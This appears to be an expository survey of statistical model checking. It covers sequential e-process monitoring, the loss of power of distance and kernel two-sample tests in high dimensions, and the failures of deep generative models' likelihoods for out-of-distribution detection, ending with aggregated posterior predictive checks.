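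In a simulation of an ice stream, the accepted model overestimated ice flow at the end of the stream by 36 per cent. The e-process took a median of 37 observations to raise an alarm, while a sequential test of the overall size of the residuals took 31.5. The main advantage of the e-process here was that the winning bettors showed which residual patterns were responsible for the alarm.

The guarantee holds only if the analyst fits the model on separate data and knows the noise level. In a test with a correct model, assuming 80 per cent of the true noise raised the false alarm rate to 23.5 per cent, and assuming half raised it to 94.5 per cent. Assuming twice the true noise produced no false alarms but increased the median time to detect a real fault from 49 observations to 247.5. Kazlauskaite therefore recommends a cautious upper estimate of the noise. The ice-stream experiment used the same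 data for fitting and checking, so Ville's inequality does not guarantee the low false alarm rate of 1 per cent seen in simulation.

### Detection delay and resetting

If the bettor has the right alternative, the logarithm of the capital grows on average by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model. For a 0.9 coin and a model that allows only 0.6, this is 0.226 per toss, the same absolute misfit that the posterior odds could not reveal. Polson and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, the expected delay before an alarm at threshold $b$ is approximately

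$$\frac{\log b}{\text{growth per observation}}$$

At a threshold of 20, this gives a delay of about 13 tosses, or up to 15 allowing for the capital overshooting the threshold. A threshold of 1,000, for a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, raises the approximate delay to only 31 tosses.

The delay is much longer if the model is right at first and fails later. Suppose the coin has a heads probability of 0.6 for 100 tosses and 0.9 after that. By the time of the change, the bettor's capital has typically shrunk by a factor of more than $10^{13}$, so an alarm takes about 150 more tosses. Giving the bettor a new £1 whenever the old one runs out would shorten the delay but break the guarantee, because unlimited new stakes eventually produce a false alarm.

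A valid alternative is to divide the original £1 among bettors who start at different times, giving $1/(j(j+1))$ of it to the one who starts at toss $j$. These shares add up to 1. The bettor who starts at toss 101 gets only about a hundredth of a penny but has lost none of it on earlier tosses, so the alarm comes after about 54 tosses instead of 150.

An analyst who expects to monitor a process indefinitely may prefer to control how often false alarms occur. One method gives a new bettor £1 before every observation and raises an alarm when the bettors' total capital reaches $A$. Because the bets are fair, the expected total when the alarm sounds equals the expected number of pounds handed out, one per observation. That total is at least $A$, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least $A$ observations. This limits the frequency of false alarms, but one is bound to occur eventually.

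After an alarm, the analyst can restart with £1 on new data. If the model is right and does not change, the chance of ever having two false alarms is at most 0.05 squared, or 0.25 per cent. If the analyst replaces the model after each alarm, every replacement has its own 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. To keep the risk for the whole series below 5 per cent, the analyst could allow 2.5 per cent for the first model, 1.25 per cent for the second, and keep halving the allowance for each later model.

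### The cost compared with a planned test

A test planned for a fixed sample size can be more powerful at that size than an e-process. For the 0.6 model, the earlier test that raises an alarm at 17 or more heads in 20 tosses has a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent and a power of 87 per cent against a 0.9 coin. Over the same 20 tosses, the e-process that uses 0.9 as its alternative has a higher false alarm rate, 3.3 per cent, and a lower power, 81 per cent.

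If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the e-process raises an alarm by the eighth toss 43 per cent of the time and by the twelfth 68 per cent of the time. If there is no alarm after twenty tosses, the analyst can keep tossing, and the probability of a false alarm will still be at most 5 per cent. An analyst with a fixed dataset and one planned check gains nothing from being able to stop early or collect more data.

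### Whether Bayesians need a correction

Many Bayesians hold that stopping rules do not matter because, by the likelihood principle, they do not affect the posterior. They can also cite a long-run guarantee. If the model and a rival are each right in half of all applications, and the analyst stops and raises an alarm when the Bayes factor against the model reaches 20, at most one alarm in 21 is false, however often the analyst checks.

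Critics reply that this guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose an analyst with a flat prior for a normal mean keeps collecting data until the 95 per cent posterior interval excludes zero. If the true mean is zero, the interval is certain to exclude it eventually, for the same reason that repeated testing eventually rejects a fair coin. A Bayesian can answer that a proper continuous prior assigns zero probability to a mean of exactly zero, and that if the true means come from that prior, the intervals contain the true mean 95 per cent of the time under any stopping rule. Chugg and colleagues accept that a subjective Bayes factor keeps its meaning under optional stopping, but note that it does not in general provide valid error rates.

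The two sides agree in practice when the model has no unknown parameters, because the Bayes factor against it is then an e-process and needs no correction. When the model has a prior and the analyst wants to test it as a serious claim about where the parameters come from, the relevant 5 per cent limit is on the false alarm rate averaged over the prior. If the prior is only a convenience and the analyst wants the limit to hold at every parameter value, they need universal inference or a similar method.

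Neither argument justifies repeatedly computing predictive p-values and stopping at the first one below 0.05. The likelihood principle does not apply to p-values. For a coin with a known heads probability, the prior predictive p-value is the ordinary p-value, so repeated checks inflate its false alarm rate too.

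## Loss of power in high-dimensional data

The more measurements each observation contains, the more ways a model can be wrong about them. A check for every possible fault at once also picks up random variation from every measurement, which can hide a fault that a narrower check would easily detect.

### A shift in an unknown direction

Suppose a model predicts a mean of zero for each of $d$ independent measurements. The analyst averages many observations of each measurement and divides the average by its standard error. This gives $d$ scores, each normal with standard deviation 1. The model is wrong, and the true means of the scores form a vector of Euclidean length 5.

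An analyst who knew the direction of this vector could project the scores onto it to get a single score with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A one-sided 5 per cent test rejects the model when this score exceeds 1.645, so its power would be $\Phi(5-1.645)$, or more than 0.99, in any number of dimensions.

An analyst who does not know the direction can add up the squared scores instead. If the model is right, this sum has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. The shift raises the mean by $5^2=25$, so the power depends on the ratio of the squared shift to $\sqrt{2d}$. For large $d$ the sum is roughly normal, which gives

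$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{\sqrt{2d}}-1.645\right)$$

In 100 dimensions the ratio is 1.77 and the power is about 0.55. An exact calculation, which includes the extra variance from the shift, gives about 0.50. In 10,000 dimensions the ratio is 0.18 and the power is 0.07, barely above the false alarm rate. More data can restore the power because the squared shift, measured in standard errors, grows in proportion to the number of observations. A hundredfold increase in dimension therefore requires ten times as many observations to keep the same power.

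The sum of squares is a sensible test when the analyst doesn't know the direction of the discrepancy. If every direction is equally likely, no other 5 per cent test has higher average power, because the likelihood ratio averaged over directions depends on the data only through this sum. To do better, the analyst has to choose a particular direction to test. A test in a direction 60 degrees from the true one still has a power of 0.80, but a test at right angles to it has a power of 0.05. In 10,000 dimensions, a direction picked at random is almost always within a degree or two of a right angle to the true one.

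### Faults of any shape

A nonparametric test looks for any difference between two distributions, which is much harder than looking for a shift in the mean. The mathematician Yuri Ingster worked out the limits of such tests in one dimension, and Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, extended his result to any number of dimensions. They consider probability densities on a unit cube with smoothness $s$. At $s=1$ there is a limit on how steeply a density can rise or fall, and larger values of $s$ mean smoother densities. The size $\varepsilon$ of a difference is the square root of the integral of its square. With $n$ observations, the smallest detectable size is of order

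$$n^{-2s/(4s+d)}$$

This is a minimax rate, meaning that it is based on each test's performance on the difference that test is worst at detecting. For differences smaller than a constant times this rate, every test's false alarm rate and worst-case chance of a miss add up to at least one half.

The proof turns the problem into one much like the mean shift. It divides each side of the cube into $\kappa$ parts, which makes $\kappa^d$ cells, and adds a small ripple to the density in each cell, with a random sign. The unknown signs play the part of the unknown direction, in $\kappa^d$ dimensions, and the squared shift is $n\varepsilon^2$. The ripples therefore stay hidden while $n\varepsilon^2$ is small compared with $\sqrt{\kappa^d}$. Smoothness limits how fine they can be, since ripples of total size $\varepsilon$ allow $\kappa$ to be at most about $\varepsilon^{-1/s}$. Substituting this value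 gives the number of observations needed:

$$n\approx\varepsilon^{-(4s+d)/(2s)}$$

With $s=1$ and ignoring constants, detecting a difference of size 0.1 takes about 300 observations in one dimension, 10 million in ten dimensions and $10^{52}$ in a hundred.

Arias-Castro and colleagues show that a chi-squared test, which counts the observations in equal bins, achieves this rate if the number of bins is chosen correctly. In 100 dimensions with $s=1$ and a billion observations, their formula for that number gives one bin per axis. Every observation then falls in the same bin, so the test cannot detect any difference. The formula gives two bins per axis only once there are $2^{52}$ observations, or about 4.5 quadrillion.

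Many earlier papers still report that nonparametric tests can detect differences of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. Arias-Castro and colleagues explain that these results fix the direction of the difference in advance and let only its size shrink. They find this hard to justify when both distributions are unknown, but accept that it can make sense when one is known. Someone checking a model is closer to the second case, because they can simulate from the model as much as they like and may know which errors would do harm. The minimax rate also describes the worst case, where the difference consists of ripples with random signs, and real faults usually have more of a pattern.

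### Energy distance and kernel tests

Analysts often check a model of complicated data by simulating a sample from it and testing whether that sample and some held-out observations come from the same distribution. Two popular tests of this kind use only the distances between pairs of points. The squared energy distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

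where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from $Q$. It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces distance with a measure of similarity called a kernel:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

The Gaussian kernel $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma^2)$ is a common choice. Its bandwidth $\gamma$ determines how close two points must be to count as similar, and many users set it to the median distance between points. With the kernel $k(x,y)=-\|x-y\|$, the squared MMD equals the squared energy distance.

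A permutation test converts either quantity into a p-value:

1. Compute the quantity for the two samples.
2. Pool the points, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute it again.
3. Repeat $N$ times, and count how many of the $N$ values are at least as large as the original.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by $N+1$.

The procedure keeps the false alarm rate at or below the nominal level in any dimension and at any sample size, but it does not guarantee a minimum power.

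A posterior predictive check can treat a whole dataset as one point among its replications. *PTED* (Stone, 2026), a paper on a software package for the energy-distance test, shows that the test then only ranks the observed point by its total distance from the other points. With 128 replications, the p-value cannot fall below 1/129, or about 0.008. Even with unlimited replications, the test produces a single rank, which limits its power.

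### Power against fair alternatives

These tests can lose power in high dimensions, although many users have believed otherwise. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, trace that belief partly to confusing estimating a quantity with testing whether it is zero. The error in a sample estimate of the squared MMD shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the dimension. *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels* (2026) still counts this kind of dimension-free convergence among the main practical advantages of energy distances. But a test can still have little power if the true squared MMD is smaller than the estimation error.

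The belief also comes from the choice of test cases. Suppose $P$ is a standard normal distribution and $Q$ is the same distribution shifted by 1. In higher dimensions, an experimenter could shift only the first coordinate by 1 or shift every coordinate by 1. Reddi and colleagues found that power had fallen quickly in an experiment that shifted one coordinate, but only slowly in one that shifted them all. Shifting every coordinate makes the problem easier as the dimension grows, because each new coordinate adds evidence.

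They call a series of alternatives "fair" if the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension increases. Shifting one coordinate by 1 keeps the divergence at 0.5, whereas shifting every coordinate by 1 makes it $d/2$. The shift of five standard errors in the first example is also fair, because the divergence between the distributions of the scores is 12.5 whatever the dimension.

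For the normal distributions with one shifted coordinate and a bandwidth of $\sqrt d$, which is close to the median choice, the squared MMD is roughly $1/(e(d+2))$. That is 0.0036 in 100 dimensions and 0.00004 in 10,000. With a much smaller bandwidth, the squared MMD shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows, and no bandwidth makes it shrink more slowly than $1/d$. The random variation in the estimate shrinks only like $1/\sqrt d$, so the ratio of signal to noise falls like $1/\sqrt d$, as it does for the sum of squares.

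In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried, both for shifts in the mean and for a change in the variance of one coordinate. They conclude that power falls polynomially against fair alternatives, though they leave a complete proof to later work. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how hard the problem is for someone who knows both distributions, so the loss of power comes from not knowing in advance how the distributions differ.

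### Differences in dependence

Later work found that in high dimensions these tests can also miss whole classes of differences. The distances between independent points become nearly equal. For standard normal data in 10,000 dimensions, they are about 141 with a standard deviation of only 1. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, show that, if the coordinates are not too strongly dependent, the squared energy distance is then approximately

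$$2\tau-\tau_P-\tau_Q$$

Here $\tau_P^2$ is twice the total variance of $P$ (the sum of the variances of its coordinates), $\tau_Q^2$ is twice the total variance of $Q$, and $\tau^2$ is the sum of the two total variances and the squared distance between the means. This expression is zero whenever $P$ and $Q$ have the same mean and the same total variance.

Suppose a model treats 1,000 measurements as independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, but they actually come in 500 identical pairs. The means and variances match, so the leading term of the energy distance is zero. However, an analyst who compared the two members of a pair would detect the error from a single observation of all 1,000 measurements.

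*Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Zhu and Shao, 2019) proves a similar result for a class of tests that includes MMD with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. If the two samples differ only in the dependence between coordinates, and the sample sizes are small or moderate, the power does not approach 1 as the dimension grows. Replacing the Euclidean distance with the sum of absolute differences makes the test sensitive to the full distribution of each coordinate, but not to the dependence between coordinates.

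Increasing the sample size restores power slowly in high dimensions. According to *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), an MMD test can detect differences only in the first two moments (means, variances and covariances) if the sample size grows more slowly than $d^{1.5}$, where $d$ is the dimension. If it grows more slowly than $d^{3.5}$, the test can detect differences only in the first four moments. In 100 dimensions, these thresholds are on the order of 1,000 and 10 million observations.

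*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) includes an extreme case in which two distributions occupy alternate corners of a cube, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. If any one coordinate is left out, the rest have the same distribution in both. With samples of 100 points, none of the kernels could distinguish the distributions by dimension 16, where each covers 32,768 corners. But if the coordinates are coded as 0 or 1, the number of ones is always even in one distribution and odd in the other, so checking whether it is even or odd distinguishes them with a single observation.

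### Widespread and confined errors

The PTED experiments show that an energy-distance test can work well when an error affects many coordinates. Stone compared two samples of 2,048 handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels, after altering one sample by adding noise to every pixel, removing some of the zeros or blending pairs of digits. PTED and MMD with a Gaussian kernel detected all three alterations with almost identical sensitivity. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the direction of greatest variation missed even the strongest noise. Removing one class of images was harder to detect in a set of colour photographs, perhaps because the classes are less distinct.

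In another experiment, Stone compared two samples of 100 from the same one-dimensional normal distribution, but replaced one point with an outlier. None of the tests detected the outlier, however extreme it was. A permutation test always puts the outlier in one of the two groups, and the distance is similar either way. The test must also allow that both samples may come from a distribution that occasionally generates such values. An analyst checking a specific model can rule that out by comparing the observed maximum with the maxima of many replicated datasets.

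Stone makes the related argument that a check can miss a large error in a single coordinate because variation in the other coordinates obscures it. The paper does not test this claim, but the first example supports it. In that setting, the sum of squares has a power of only 0.07 to detect a shift of five standard errors in one of 10,000 coordinates. The image experiments provide little evidence about such errors because adding noise or blending digits changes many pixels at once.

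*Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (Rolke, 2026) compares many tests in two and five dimensions. The two-sample studies used samples of 200, and Rolke chose the differences so that the best test would have roughly 80 to 90 per cent power. An MMD test that combines ten bandwidths did best on average, with a mean power of 90 per cent in two dimensions and 82 per cent in five. Because Rolke chose the differences separately for each case, the gap between these figures does not measure the effect of dimension.

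No test was reliable everywhere. In five dimensions, the smallest set of tests that covered every case was MMD, a test based on five nearest neighbours and a distance test by Biswas and Ghosh. The Biswas and Ghosh test had a mean power of only 38 per cent, but it worked in cases where the others did poorly. Rolke also found that simulating more points is an easy way to gain power when checking a model against simulated data. Simulating five times as many points as there were real ones raised the mean power of MMD in five dimensions from 73 to 87 per cent.

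Tests can also lose power when a model predicts a response from a large amount of context. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models*, simulated a response equal to the sum of two context variables plus noise, or to a single variable plus noise when there was only one. Their faulty model reversed the sign of the sum in a proportion of cases, which changes the link between response and context but not the overall distribution of responses. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which each test detected the fault, with 800 observations and the sign reversed in 40 per cent of cases.

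| Context variables | New test | Nearest neighbours | Kernel regression | MMD on context and response together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 71.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 28.4 |
| 200 | 89.6 | 19.8 | 39.6 | 4.6 |
| 2,000 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

With 2,000 context variables and reversals in 80 per cent of cases, the new test had a power of 80.6 per cent, compared with 4.2 per cent for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test. Jin and colleagues prove that, as the number of irrelevant context variables grows, the joint MMD approaches a multiple of the MMD between the responses alone, which is zero here. Part of the MMD test's disadvantage comes from the design, since it compared 400 real responses with 400 simulated ones while the new test used all 800 pairs.

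The new test trains neural networks on half the data to generate responses for a given context. It then uses the networks to compare real and model responses in the other half, and repeats the process with the halves swapped. The context enters only through the networks, which can learn that just two variables matter. The theory assumes that the networks converge to the true distributions, which Jin and colleagues do not prove for any particular network. With only one or ten context variables, the nearest-neighbour and kernel-regression tests did better.

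### Ways to regain power

Every remedy increases the test's power against some faults and reduces it against others. The next table gives the power of four 5 per cent tests against the earlier shift of five standard errors in 10,000 dimensions, both when the shift lies in one coordinate and when it is equal in all of them. The analyst knows that any shift is upward.

| Test | Shift in one coordinate | Equal shift in all coordinates |
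|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Largest score | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Average score | 0.06 | over 0.99 |
| Direction learned from half the data | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The largest and average scores are low-dimensional summaries that the analyst chooses in advance, like the discrepancies in a posterior predictive check. The largest score has far more power than the sum of squares to detect a shift in one coordinate, and the average score has far more power to detect an equal shift in all coordinates. Neither is better than the sum of squares for the other kind of shift. Using both, each at the 2.5 per cent level, gives a power of 0.68 for a shift in one coordinate and over 0.99 for an equal shift in all. Combining a few complementary checks therefore loses little power, which agrees with Rolke's advice to use a small set of different tests. Neither summary would detect equal numbers of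 small upward and downward shifts.

When no good summary is available, the analyst can try to learn one. A classifier two-sample test trains a classifier on half the data to distinguish real observations from simulated ones, then measures its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, the classifier will be right about half the time. With 1,000 held-out cases, an accuracy above about 52.6 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level. Tests with learned kernels split the data in the same way, training the measure of similarity on the first half and running the test on the second.

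Learning the direction of the shift also loses power in high dimensions, because the direction must be estimated from the training data. In the last row of the table, the analyst estimates the direction from half the data and tests along it with the other half. Even in 100 dimensions, this test has a power of only about 0.33, less than the sum of squares. Power can be higher if the analyst can assume a simple pattern. For example, if the analyst tests only the coordinate with the largest score, the power is about 0.8 when the shift is in one of the 100 coordinates, but about 0.1 when there is an equal shift in all 100.

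Learned tests rely on similar assumptions. *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression* (2026) builds a test from a classifier and requires that only a small share of the measurements help separate the samples. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) trains a network to find a low-dimensional projection in which the samples differ, and favours projections that use few coordinates. A badly trained projection lowers that test's power but does not raise its false alarm rate.

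Graph-based tests join each point to its near neighbours and count the links between points from the same sample. The classic version reports a difference if too few links run between the samples. Chen (2026) explains in *Cursive* why this fails in high dimensions when one sample is more spread out. Points from the wider sample lie in an outer shell, where they are so far apart that their nearest neighbours are often in the narrower sample. The narrower sample then has more internal links than expected and the wider one has fewer, and the two effects largely cancel. Chen and Jerome Friedman's generalised test considers the two counts separately.

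In a simulation with samples of 100, Chen made one distribution wider than the other by a factor of $1+1/\sqrt d$. The generalised test kept a power close to 1 up to 30,000 dimensions, while the power of the energy and MMD tests fell substantially. This is a fair alternative, since the Kullback-Leibler divergence stays near 1, so tests do not inevitably lose power against fair alternatives. But the difference lies in one simple feature, the squared length of the observations. It differs between the samples by about 1.1 standard deviations, and a test on length alone would almost always detect it. In the simulations of *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026), which pairs up points in another way, the best test depended on the kind of difference.

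Tests may still have useful power if the data have fewer dimensions than they appear to. For example, the pixels of a photograph vary together in limited ways, so realistic images may lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If both distributions lie on the same surface of dimension $d_0$, Arias-Castro and colleagues show that $d_0$ replaces $d$ in the minimax rate. With $d_0=5$, detecting a difference of size 0.1 at $s=1$ takes about 30,000 observations instead of $10^{52}$. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that the power of kernel tests also depends on the dimension of the surface, even if some noise pushes the data off it. However, their condition is stricter and would require about a billion observations in this example.

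These results concern differences along the surface. A faulty model may instead generate points slightly off it, and Stone notes that such errors can be easy to see yet hardly change the distances between points. A common response is to compare the data using the internal features of a neural network trained on similar data. This can make differences that affect those features much easier to detect, but the comparison will miss any error that leaves them unchanged.

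## Checks on flexible generative models

A check can lose power even on one-dimensional data if the model is flexible enough to match any feature the analyst examines. Suppose an analyst measures the curve $1/(1+x^2)$ at the eleven integers from −5 to 5, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. Not knowing the formula, the analyst fits a polynomial of degree ten, with a flat prior on its eleven coefficients.

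A polynomial of this degree can pass through any eleven points, so at each measured $x$ the posterior mean of the curve equals the measurement. The posterior predictive p-value is therefore exactly 0.5 for every weighted sum of the measurements and for the chi-squared discrepancy, whatever the measurements are. This is the case $r=1$ in the earlier large-sample formula.

The polynomial's predictions are badly wrong between the measured points. Apart from the effects of noise, it predicts 1.58 at $x=4.5$, with a predictive standard deviation of 0.10, while the real height is 0.05. A single held-out measurement would miss the prediction by about 16 standard deviations there, but by only about three at $x=0.5$. A parabola misses the original eleven measurements by about 20 times the noise and fails any sensible in-sample check, but it predicts 0.02 at $x=4.5$.

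Held-out data reveal the polynomial's errors because they include points where its predictions are wrong. Some of the worst errors neural networks make are on inputs unlike anything in the training data, and held-out data from the same source contain no such inputs.

### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

A generative model of images learns a probability density from examples. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed using such a density to decide when to distrust a classifier's answer. If a new input has a very low density, the classifier probably saw few inputs like it in training.

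*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a network that converts images to random noise and back without loss, which makes the density of any image easy to calculate. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the training photographs averaged 3.39 and held-out photographs 3.46. Photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the model's density for a house number was typically about $2^{3300}$ times its density for a held-out CIFAR-10 photograph.

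A model trained on images of clothing also assigned higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. An autoregressive network, which predicts one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder behaved the same way. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to the CIFAR-10 photographs, so the effect was not symmetric.

### Typical sets

One proposed explanation is that draws from a high-dimensional distribution can almost never fall near its point of highest density. For example, the density of a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is about $10^{667}$ times higher at the centre than at a typical draw. Yet nearly all draws lie about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ from the centre, because there is far more volume further out.

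The typical set makes this precise. The entropy $H$ of a distribution $p$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over draws from $p$. A batch of $N$ outcomes belongs to the typical set if its own average is within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the entropy:

$$\left|-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)-H\right|\le\varepsilon$$

For large $N$, almost every batch drawn from $p$ belongs to this set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers have a high density but lie outside the model's typical set, which would explain why the CIFAR-10 model never generates them. They turned the definition into a test:

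1. Estimate the entropy by averaging $-\log p(x)$ over the training images.
2. Compute the same average for a batch of new images, and take its distance from the entropy.
3. Draw many batches of the same size from held-out images of the familiar kind, and compute their distances.
4. Raise an alarm if the new batch's distance exceeds 99 per cent of those.

With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42 per cent of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. But it reduces each batch to one number, and cannot detect a difference when that number matches the value for the training data. An autoregressive model trained on images of clothing gave images of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1 per cent of batches of 25 letters. A maximum mean discrepancy test, which also had access to the images, flagged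 every batch of ten.

### A faulty model or a faulty measure

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute these failures to the fitted model. One would not expect to find a house number in CIFAR-10 no matter how many photographs were added from the same source, so a correct model should give house numbers a density of zero.

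A tiny error can make a generative model assign more probability to an impossible image than to a genuine one. Suppose a million images are equally probable and another hundred are impossible, but a model moves one ten-thousandth of the total probability from the million and divides it equally among the hundred. Each impossible image now has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each possible one. The average log probability of genuine images falls by only 0.0001, and an analyst who simulated 1,000 images from the model would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one impossible image. Neither the held-out likelihood nor an inspection of the simulated images would be likely to reveal the error.

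Zhang and colleagues also find the typical set arbitrary. Among sequences of 100 binary digits, each a 1 with probability 0.75, the all-ones sequence is the most probable, but the typical set excludes it because typical sequences have about 75 ones. Replacing one sequence in the set that has 75 ones with the all-ones sequence would make the set slightly more probable without changing its size. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore give no reason to treat the all-ones sequence as an anomaly.

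They argue that the typicality test works because it compensates for a known error, which is that the model assigns too high a density to some unfamiliar images. To support this, they trained an autoregressive model to give such images low densities. It still gave familiar images a high likelihood, so good solutions exist that ordinary training does not find.

They also prove that no test of a single input can beat guessing against every alternative, even if the analyst knows the true density. For example, moving every draw from a standard two-dimensional normal distribution onto a diagonal line, while keeping its distance from the centre, does not change the distribution of the draws' densities under the original model. No test based on density can therefore detect the change, although a plot of the draws would make it obvious.

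Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object to density itself. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates, the same weakness that affects the Evans and Moshonov test. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the data, the new density is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}$$

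Stretching a region lowers its density without changing which events are rare. A suitable change of variables $f$ makes the density uniform, and then neither density nor typicality distinguishes any point from any other. In one example, nearly all the pixels in an image are close to black and a few are white. The white pixels fall in such a narrow range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones. Tests based on either measure accept the white pixels and flag a dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

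Zhang and colleagues reply that changing coordinates cannot give a positive density to an image whose density is zero. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data would make every image's density positive. The disagreement matters less in practice, because neural density models usually assign positive density everywhere, so their densities depend on the coordinates.

A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because it divides the model's density by the density under an explicit background distribution, and the volume factors cancel. But the analyst must then specify what unfamiliar inputs would look like, just as a "none of the above" hypothesis needs a likelihood.

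### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer models still assign higher density to simpler images. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under a flow, two autoregressive models, a diffusion model and other networks. Smooth, simple images ranked highest and busy ones lowest. For one autoregressive model, density and JPEG compressibility had a rank correlation of 0.90.

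They then retrained the flow on a single complex image. The retrained flow's ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the fully trained flow's ranking. The ranking therefore seems to come mostly from the networks and how they learn. This fits estimation error better than a property of the photographs' true distribution, though Lu and colleagues leave the cause open.

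Smoothness has a similar effect in recordings of brain activity. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that more heavily smoothed recordings had higher likelihoods. The effect is apparently rare in tabular data, judging by the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

More accurate density estimates may not improve the detection of unfamiliar data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Under the correct model of the familiar data, a familiar point has a higher density than an unfamiliar one 86 per cent of the time. Under a wrong model centred far to the left, the figure rises to 92 per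 cent, because the density then falls as values increase. Similarly, a model of image features from a classifier became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images as the researchers made its fit worse.

The cause of the failure remains disputed. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) still attributes it to typical sets, and *LACToS* (2026), a paper on locating anomalies within images, says typicality works better than likelihood for judging whole images. Typicality could work better even if Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause.

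### Aggregated posterior predictive checks

One can separately check whether the data a model generates resemble real data. Many generative models describe each observation $x$ through a few hidden numbers, its latent variables $z$. Such a model draws $z$ from a simple prior, often a standard normal, and a network converts $z$ into a distribution for $x$. In a variational autoencoder, a second network, the encoder, approximates the posterior of $z$ given $x$.

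After training, the latent variables inferred from real data often form clusters or other patterns that the prior lacks. Practitioners increasingly keep the simple prior for training but generate new data from a distribution fitted to the inferred values. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, propose a check for this two-stage procedure. It simulates latent variables from the aggregated posterior,

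$$q_{\text{agg}}(z)=\int p(z\mid x)\,p_0(x)\,dx$$

where $p_0$ is the true distribution of the data. In practice the check works as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts, for training, aggregation and checking, and fit the model to the first.
2. Pick an observation at random from the aggregation part, draw $z$ from its posterior, and generate a new observation from that $z$.
3. Repeat this until the replicated dataset is as large as the checking part.
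4. Compute the discrepancy in many such datasets, and report the proportion in which it is at least as large as in the checking part.

Ordinary checks fall short for flexible generative models. A posterior predictive check uses the same data for fitting and testing. A held-out check that draws $z$ from the prior tests a distribution that the practitioner does not use. A third check generates one replicate for each observation in a fixed set, but ignores how much such sets vary. In one of Dutta and Moran's simulated settings, their formula implies that this third check, at a nominal 5 per cent level, could reject a correct model 43 per cent of the time.

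The new check is calibrated in large samples if the discrepancy has the right spread and almost exactly the right mean under the simulated data. Any error in that mean must be small compared with the sampling error in the checking part of the data, so that part must be much smaller than the other two. With 5,000 observations for aggregation and 1,000 for checking, sampling error in the aggregation part alone can raise the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to nearly 7 per cent when the discrepancy is a mean.

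Dutta and Moran first tried the aggregated check on a linear model with two latent variables. When the true latent variables formed two clusters instead of following the normal prior, checks using the other two kinds of replicate almost always rejected the model. The aggregated check gave approximately uniform p-values, and the simulated data looked realistic.

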